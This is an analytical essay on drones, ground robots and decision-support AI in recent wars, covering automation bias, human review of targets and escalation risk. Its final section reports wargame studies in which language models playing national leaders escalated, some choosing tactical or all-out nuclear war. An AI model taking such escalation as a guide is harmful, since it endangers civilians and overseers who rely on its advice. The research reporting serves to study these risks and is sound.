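President Zelensky announced in 2026 that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. He said that the Russian soldiers surrendered and that Ukraine suffered no casualties (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*). He didn't claim that the machines acted by themselves. In a similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, people remotely controlled all the robots. Farrell (2026) writes in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative in latest move* that ground robots in Ukraine are still almost never autonomous. A person usually drives them over Starlink, the American satellite internet service.

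Whether such an attack captures ground depends partly on how capture is defined. Farrell notes that even after the best-known robot assaults, Ukrainians did not consider a position taken until soldiers occupied it. In September Fedorov still described a first successful assault without infantry as a goal for the next 12 months. He may mean a more demanding kind of assault than the one Zelensky announced.

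Ground robots have proved much more useful for carrying things. Drones have made it close to suicidal to drive supplies to the front or evacuate the wounded in an ordinary vehicle. Zelensky said robots carried out 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports a later defence ministry count of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions alone for the year so far. The two counts may not cover the same units, but the growth is probably real.

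Armed ground robots attract more attention than unarmed ones but do less. Bondar said at the CSIS event in May 2025 that shooting was the least useful thing ground robots did, because it is hard to shoot accurately from a small vehicle on rough terrain. Some units have since improved on this, but a robot with a machine gun still runs out of ammunition and battery power, and a person has to go out to resupply it.

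None of these missions needed a machine that could decide whom to attack. They show that remote control can already take soldiers out of some of the most dangerous jobs, as long as the connection holds. Autonomous driving would help when the connection fails, and a robot that drives itself back with a wounded soldier raises none of the legal problems of a weapon that selects targets.

### Cables, decoys and interceptors

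Bondar told the CSIS audience that AI is used on drones mainly to overcome jamming, but that Ukrainian developers found it much simpler to control them through a fibre-optic cable. The cable also gives the pilot a better picture than radio does. Manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 km, though the heavy reel of cable leaves less room for explosives.

Fibre-optic control is no longer a stopgap. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026), 231 of the 650 drone models that Ukraine approved for military use between January and September 2026 use it. The count doesn't show how many of each model the army flies. A fibre-optic drone also won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition. Steckler reports that the Shrike 10 Fiber, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall with a British partner,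 scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judges considered ease of use and speed of production as well as performance.

Control by cable weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to let drones choose their targets. Within about 40 km of the front, a pilot with a cable can usually keep control to the end. Cables can't reach a convoy 240 km away, so software matters more there. But even at long range, Ukraine has done well without full autonomy. When CSIS wrote, the Lyutyi, a drone with a range of more than 1,250 km, reportedly accounted for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, and an operator still flew most of its final approaches by hand.

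Deception works against both pilots and software. Both armies put out inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, dig fake bunkers, lay smoke, and wear cloaks that hide body heat from thermal cameras. If a pilot locks on to a plywood gun, terminal guidance only makes the drone more likely to hit it. If three in ten of the targets that pilots select are fakes, and 75 percent of drones hit the selected target, about 52 percent of drones hit something real. Steckler adds that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

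A drone that sends and receives no signals is immune to jamming and harder to detect. Zakharchenko reports that the AI-enabled Molniyas may get past conventional drone detectors, probably because many detectors rely on radio signals. But the Molniya is still a slow aircraft that another drone can ram. In late June 2026 Ukrainian crews used interceptor drones to shoot down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). The defence ministry's list of newly approved models includes 42 interceptors. Autonomy has therefore moved part of the contest from radio to physical interception, which requires sensors, cheap interceptors and enough crews.

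### Eight barriers to adoption

Ukraine's experience may not transfer quickly to richer armies. Steckler uses autonomous drones as a case study of why the American military adopts AI slowly, and sorts the causes into eight groups.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Unmanned ships still spot whales less reliably than people do |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the drones at home |
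| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline instead of thousands, mostly a model costing about $100,000 each |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large drone ill suited to jamming |
| Industrial challenges | American factories depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation | Early tests did not prepare the Switchblade, a small attack drone, for Russian jamming |
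| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off an AI software update, unsure about using it in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Steckler served in a squadron that flew Apache helicopters together with Shadow drones. The Army named it the top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, although crews elsewhere had already concluded that the drones were useless to them. His account is a reason to be wary of official claims of success, including claims about AI.

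He expects a war for survival to remove most of these obstacles, as it did in Ukraine, where senior officers at first dismissed both FPV and fibre-optic drones as too primitive. Technical and industrial problems would take longer to solve, and integrating new weapons into an army is complicated however urgent the need. He worries most that the war could end before the change was complete. Simple weapons can reach combat faster. The LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, was flying in combat less than a year after its small manufacturer won a $30 million contract in summer 2025.

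Most of the eight barriers have little to do with the software's intelligence. Better AI would ease the technical problems and perhaps some of the testing, but it wouldn't make a congressional committee more willing to give up an aircraft it favours. For the next few years, an army could probably gain more from removing these barriers than from putting better AI on its drones.

### Who makes the parts

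China makes more than 80 percent of the drones sold worldwide and 90 percent of those on the American commercial market. It is also on course to control the market for the older, simpler chips that run flight controls, radios and sensors. The United States limits Chinese components in its weapons, though many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer told Steckler that these limits make building drones in America "literally 100 times more expensive". American wages also raise the cost. A Ukrainian drone company pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

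Ukraine also still depends on China for parts, although CSIS reports that China has banned the sale of key drone and electronic parts to it. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China, according to The Insider.

American companies lead in chips for onboard AI, but Russia has still obtained some. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile. Markings on the module showed that it was made in March 2025, years after Western export restrictions began. Nvidia told reporters that it can't track each device once a reseller has it.

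In a war over Taiwan, the United States would be fighting the country that supplies many of its drone parts. Stockpiles of motors and batteries might matter more than the quality of the software. Other countries' dependence on Chinese parts also gives China a way to limit their automation without a treaty.

### Have drones revolutionised war?

Even before AI guidance became common, sceptics doubted that drones had revolutionised war. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (*International Security*, 2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They rejected the claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states catch up with strong ones, or end close combat. They saw drones as part of an old contest between forces trying to hide and forces trying to find them. They argued that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and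 work well only with skilled crews and support from other weapons.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the fighting in Ukraine also resembled earlier wars. Both armies were losing tanks at rates similar to those of the world wars. Attacks still failed against deep, well-prepared defences and succeeded against shallow ones, and soldiers who spread out and used cover could still survive.

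Events since then have weakened some of these claims. Jamming was the main reason for doubting small drones, but that reason is now much weaker. Axe recalls Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team from late 2024 and became disillusioned because jamming disrupted his FPV drones so easily. Axe thinks Jajcay was right at the time but that guidance has since largely solved the problem. Guidance also reduces the need for skilled crews, which Calcara's team had considered a barrier for weaker armies. A navy as small as Ukraine's could hardly have neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with older weapons.

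Other claims have held up well. Drones have not made attacking easier in Ukraine, because they can strike troops who gather in the open. They have not ended close combat either, since soldiers still have to take prisoners and hold ground. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS said, "On the battlefield I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier. Only drones," but added that he saw Ukrainians when he surrendered.

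Cables, decoys and interceptors fit the theory of hiding and finding better than a theory of revolution, because each new method of attack has led to a countermeasure, often within months. In a revolution, one army would keep winning campaigns because of its drones, even after its opponent had adapted to them. The strikes on Russian convoys come closest to this, and Axe thinks they may prove decisive. But he was writing only a few months after they began, and armies can adapt their supply lines too.

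If survival depends on dispersing and hiding, as Biddle argues, future targets will be small, scattered and well disguised. Fully autonomous weapons would then face the targets that are hardest for recognition software to identify and most easily confused with civilians.

### Faster strikes in Iran

In the American campaign in Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, but this speed did not bring strategic success. Steckler compares this to the hundreds of thousands of bombing missions over Vietnam. The speed also didn't prevent terrible mistakes, such as an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. The strike was under formal investigation when Steckler wrote, and he doesn't report whether AI helped choose the target.

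Iran is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because Maven is only a decision-support system and no one can know how the campaign would have gone at a slower pace. The campaign does, however, count against the assumption that whoever strikes fastest wins. Hitting more targets helps when destroying them is enough to achieve the aim, as it may be when an army wants to cut supplies to a section of the front. But a government determined to hold out can lose thousands of buildings and launchers without changing its mind.

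## Whether people can supervise fast automated systems

Most positions on automated weapons, from the ICRC's to the Pentagon's, rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. That person needs time to check and some way of knowing that the machine is wrong. American crews had little of either when their Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

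### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where aircraft are easier to confuse with missiles. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, warned in 1992 that relying on its automatic mode would lead to trouble.

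The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. The battery sent a radio identification request but received no reply, probably because the Tornado had a power failure that its cockpit instruments may not have shown. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen.

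The causes began well before that minute. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and was broad enough to include a descending jet. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft nearby. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures.

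Commanders then kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. The command centre agreed, and seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all the operators increasingly confident. Hawley says there was no missile, only a false track caused by radar interference. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report was very weak confirmation of the first.

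Accounts differ on what happened next. The Washington Post, citing Central Command, reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge told the batteries only to bring their launchers to ready, so that they could fire if necessary. In his account, the first available launcher then fired because the system was in automatic mode, without anyone having decided to fire. The missile searched for a target, found one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

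The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one for every 20,000 flights, but 18 percent of the Patriots' 11 engagements, because there were so few enemy missiles.

The board recommended giving operators more control, but that helps only if they can use it. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who watch a machine work correctly for hours lose concentration and respond slowly when something goes wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the Patriot's classifications,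 but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

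People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people trust AI too readily, but these figures include changes to the correct answer, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5, so taking advice can be sensible.

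In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In an easier round, where participants could see enough to check the AI, cadets followed its wrong advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The cadets had done much better during practice, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

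Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they take as a sign of algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machines. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. If so, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. It is more likely that many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

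The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a decision-support system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the AI did, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

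This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. It does not show that they catch its mistakes, since someone who distrusts every AI proposal will also approve fewer strikes, rejecting good and bad ones alike. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and a reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether they were more careful because researchers were watching.

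Other simulations have had mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot gave random advice about whether to kill, and participants' accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both experiments. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy. The Australian Army Research Centre found that people in realistic simulations sometimes did not take an AI's information into account.

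Training and the chance to check the evidence seem to help, but these experiments provide little evidence about long shifts. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to reproduce the boredom Hawley describes.

### Reviewing targets in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza, the Israeli military used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. The passage also cites reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. JUSTICE, a magazine published by an association of Jewish lawyers, says only a commander in the Israeli military can make the final decision to use force,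 but this does not establish how long commanders take.

Kahn and colleagues instead point to how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. If they are right, more careful reviewers might not have prevented many mistakes. Suppose commanders require at least an 80 percent chance that a target is correct. A reviewer who follows that rule perfectly will still approve wrong targets, about one in five if every target only just meets the minimum.

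During the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI can reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds. In that statement, he did not say how long people spend on each decision.

One official gave a figure of 5,000 targets a day for Maven. At that rate, a single approver working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each target. Spending ten minutes on each would take 833 hours of work a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If the 18th Airborne Corps's team of about 20 worked eight hours each and only reviewed proposed targets, they would have less than two minutes for each one.

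American forces struck fewer than 5,000 targets a day. Steckler's total of 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day, though the pace was much faster at the start. The table gives the number of people needed to review each target once.

| Time per target | 5,000 proposals a day | 1,000 strikes, as on the first day | 340 strikes, the daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 people | 2 people | 1 person |
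| 10 minutes | 104 people | 21 people | 7 people |
| 1 hour | 625 people | 125 people | 43 people |

On an average day, seven people could have divided up the targets that were struck and spent ten minutes on each. A large military has enough staff for that, so fast software does not force it to approve strikes hastily. It may still be hard to review how the 340 targets were chosen. A War on the Rocks article warns of a "triage trap", in which AI narrows the options before a commander knows a choice has been made. If software ranks the proposals and officers look only at the top of the list, they will miss any better option further down.

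Checking each target also does not limit how many are attacked. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. In his example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year while an AI system produces 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. An army could review every target correctly and still cause far more destruction than before. He suggests a stricter rule for AI-assisted strikes, such as presuming them illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

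### The school in Minab

The airstrike on the school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers. It was still under formal investigation when Steckler wrote in August 2026, and he reports no finding that AI helped choose the target. Until that is established, the strike is not evidence of automation bias or of a failure by Maven.

To determine whether automation caused a mistaken strike on a school, investigators would need to find out whether software proposed the building, how old its information was, and what the person who approved the strike saw. An army could make the same mistake without AI if its database were outdated. A reviewer with ten minutes could also miss the mistake if everything on the screen came from that database. Extra time helps most when the reviewer can check a separate source, such as recent video or someone who knows the area.

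### Setting limits in advance

Some military thinkers believe people will be too slow to approve individual attacks in a future war. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, call plans to keep a human in the loop "unrealistic". They expect the pace of battle to overwhelm commanders, who would then take risky shortcuts. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

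This argument is strong when defending against many missiles at once. Hawley agrees that crews who supervise too closely during such an attack could be overwhelmed. The argument is much weaker for bombing a building, because the building will still be there after people take time to review the strike.

Even when people cannot approve each shot, they can decide beforehand where a weapon may attack, for how long and against what. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people in a very fast war might act like a coach on the sidelines, changing the general instructions without controlling each move. The ICRC's proposals also rely on people setting limits in advance, and doing so can satisfy the requirement for human judgement in Directive 3000.09.

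Such limits can give a weapon far fewer chances to make mistakes. In an invented example, two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of an area, and a drone mistakes 2 percent of them for military trucks. If the drone watches 10 square kilometres for three hours, it encounters 60 civilian vehicles and makes 1.2 mistakes on average. If it watches two square kilometres for half an hour with the same software, it encounters two and makes 0.04 mistakes on average, 30 times fewer.

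The Patriot inquiries suggested similar measures. The British inquiry said the definition of a hostile missile should have been narrower, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Either change might have saved the Tornado without giving its crew or the Patriot operators more time.

But people can also set the limits badly. The broad definition that matched the Tornado was a rule someone had programmed in advance. Circumstances can also change after launch, for example if refugees enter an area that was empty an hour earlier. A drone that loses satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its permitted area, although a timer would still work. Tight limits also prevent the attacker from hitting some targets, and an enemy who learns the limits can stay outside them.

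### Matching supervision to the task

How closely people should supervise a machine depends on how much time they have, how easily they can recognise a mistake, and how much harm the mistake would do.

| Task | Suitable supervision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies | A person on call | The robot can usually stop and wait for help |
| Striking buildings, people or ordinary vehicles | A person approves each attack | Civilians are hard to distinguish, and there is often time to check |
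| Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship | A person watches and can stop the system | Approving each shot may take too long |
| Attacking warships or radars beyond radio range | A person sets strict limits before launch | Nobody can intervene later, but the targets are fairly distinctive |

A person supervising a missile defence system must have time to stop it from firing. If a crew needs 40 seconds to check an aircraft with headquarters and the system fires after ten, being able to intervene is of little use. The crew could switch to semi-automatic mode when friendly aircraft are nearby and save automatic mode for heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board expected future Patriot crews to face aircraft and missiles at the same time, so letting crews set different rules for each would be better still.

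Where people approve each attack, commanders could measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by adding false targets to the review queue, with safeguards to prevent strikes on them. If reviewers rejected all 59 false targets in a varied set, the commander could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than 5 percent of similar mistakes. At 5,000 proposals a day, the test would add only about 1 percent to the workload. Commanders would need to repeat it late in long shifts and during intense fighting, when reviewers are most likely to stop checking carefully.

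## Whether automated forces make war more likely or harder to stop

An American Patriot crew shot down a British jet in 2003. The two countries were allies, and an inquiry followed. The same mistake against a rival's aircraft during a crisis could start a war. Even without a mistake, automation could make war more likely if leaders find it easier to fight when only machines are at risk. But it could also calm a crisis, because a government may feel less need to hit back after losing a machine than after losing a crew.

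### Cheaper wars

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that the deaths of a country's own soldiers make endless war politically impossible. Autonomous weapons would prevent many of those deaths. A powerful state could then invade a weaker one with little protest at home, and the weaker state, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Two well-matched powers might fight more small clashes, any of which could escalate.

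The argument holds even if the weapons obey the law and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Better software makes the problem worse, because more capable weapons let an attacker risk fewer soldiers. Even if automation cut the deaths in each war by 40 percent, total deaths would rise if wars became more than two-thirds more frequent.

Suppose a leader attacks when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. The gain is the chance of winning, p, times the value of victory, V. The loss is the money spent, M, plus the political damage from soldiers' deaths, D. With invented values of p = 0.5, V = 10, M = 2 and D = 4, the gain is 5 and the loss is 6, so the leader stays at peace. If machines cut D to 1, the loss falls to 3 and the leader attacks. But the defender can buy machines too. If they lower the attacker's chance of winning to 0.25, the gain falls to 2.5, which is less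 than 3, and the leader stays at peace. The danger is therefore greatest when only one side can automate, or when an attacker overestimates its chances.

None of this requires weapons that choose their own targets, because remotely flown drones spare soldiers too.

Survey experiments support part of the argument. According to Lawfare, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online and gave each a hypothetical news story. The American Prospect reports that people were noticeably more willing to use force when drones spared American soldiers. But the prospect of civilian deaths reduced support more than anything else, so an automated war that killed many foreign civilians could become unpopular even if no American soldiers died. The respondents were not a random sample of the public.

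McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue that such studies may overstate the effect, because leaders may choose drones for the conflicts where ground troops would face the most danger. Surveys also measure opinions rather than decisions. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites research in which American presidents and security officials were also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. However, sending a drone is a much smaller step than starting a war.

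Low casualties might also make wars last longer. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". If he is right, two governments whose machines were destroying each other might feel little pressure to settle.

### Flash war

The term "flash war" comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Trading programs had reacted to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further, faster than people could intervene. Scharre fears that rival autonomous weapons could trigger one another in a similar way.

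Whether an exchange of fire grows depends on how strongly each side responds, not how quickly. Suppose every attack provokes a counterattack r times as large. If r is 0.5, the tenth counterattack is about a thousandth the size of the first attack (0.5^10). If r is 1.5, it is about 58 times as large (1.5^10). Speed affects how much time leaders have to stop the exchange. Ten rounds take two and a half days at six hours a round, long enough for leaders to talk and change their orders, but less than two minutes at ten seconds a round.

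War is much harder to interrupt than share trading. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too sharply, and after the 2010 crash they cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody has the power to suspend a fight between two armies in this way or to undo the sinking of a ship. "There's no rough way to call timeout," Scharre said. War is slower than trading in most respects, because weapons have to travel to their targets and launchers run out of missiles, though cyberattacks and jamming come closer to the speed of trading.

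No war is known to have started this way, but that is only weak evidence of safety, because rival armies have not yet faced each other with large numbers of autonomous weapons. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" about how far military AI could transform deterrence and strategic stability.

### Petrov's judgement

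Scharre's main example of what a person can add is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow one night in September 1983. The warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. The satellites behind the warning were new, and Petrov did not fully trust them. He also thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar operators told him they saw nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, but reported a malfunction, and he was right. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

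Petrov had minutes to think, and he was dealing with a false alarm on one side rather than two machines reacting to each other. People also escalate without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission, which nearly led to American strikes on Cuba.

Scharre accepts that AI might give leaders earlier and more reliable warning, and so more time to decide. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a language model in Petrov's place might understand the stakes and reason about why only five missiles were coming. Such a model could have helped Petrov as an adviser, but letting it decide alone would have removed his chance to doubt it. Scharre also thinks people are better than machines at following vague orders, such as permission to defend themselves without starting a war.

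Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested how military people respond when a rival shoots down one of their aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia has a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an invented American ally, and shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

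| Result | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Seven games is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes with either type of aircraft, random assignment would have given all three the crewed plane only once in 35 times.

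The teams that lost a drone suggested sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. But one army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot survived.

All these people were deciding how the United States should respond to the loss of one fairly cheap drone. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way.

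Drones can make reprisals more common even if each shootdown is less likely to lead to one. A rival that expects no retaliation may shoot down more drones, as players did in another of Lin-Greenberg's games. The average number of reprisals is the number of flights, times the chance of a shootdown, times the chance that a shootdown leads to a reprisal. In an invented example, crewed flights have a 1 percent chance of being shot down and an 80 percent chance of a reprisal if they are, so 100 flights lead to 0.8 reprisals on average. For drones, the chances are 4 percent and 5 percent, so 100 flights lead to only 0.2. But if the state sends 500 drones because they seem safe, the average rises to 1.

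This complicates a recommendation by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield so that war still puts their own side's lives at risk. That risk could make a government slower to start a war, but if those people were killed, a clash could be harder to contain. Crews can also help deter an attack. Some of Lin-Greenberg's players chose a crewed bomber over a similar drone because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both.

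### RAND's game in East Asia

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a war game that combined uncrewed forces with decisions made at machine speed. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance a dominant China, and all of them have AI and autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account of the game.

China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American side could not understand. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The American and Japanese forces then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China answered with a full-scale missile attack that damaged the American and Japanese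 fleets and caused casualties. The United States and Japan withdrew, and China declared victory.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but the players' moves look little like a flash crash. American and Japanese players deliberately sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable. The game offers better evidence that attacks on machines can lead to attacks on people. China may have seen uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets, yet each attack brought a fight between crews closer. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

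RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In its wargame, the American and Japanese forces were closer to the safer arrangement, but this left China to choose when to escalate. This was one game, and other players might have ended it differently.

### Language models as national leaders

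Researchers have also tested general-purpose language models in the roles of presidents and generals. These experiments are relevant to tools like Maven, in which such models help officers compare plans. They have little bearing on narrow drone software such as vehicle detectors, which cannot make threats or interpret diplomatic messages.

Two early studies caused much of the alarm. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared two OpenAI models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose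 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4, the number was 8. When the models simulated discussions among the players, telling them that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the outcome.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reply that users can control much of this escalation. They repeated a version of the first experiment with a small model. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced escalation by 48 percent. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced escalation by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words of instruction can change the outcome so much, a hurried officer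 could also make a model more aggressive by accident.

Newer models have not reliably escalated less. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
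|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

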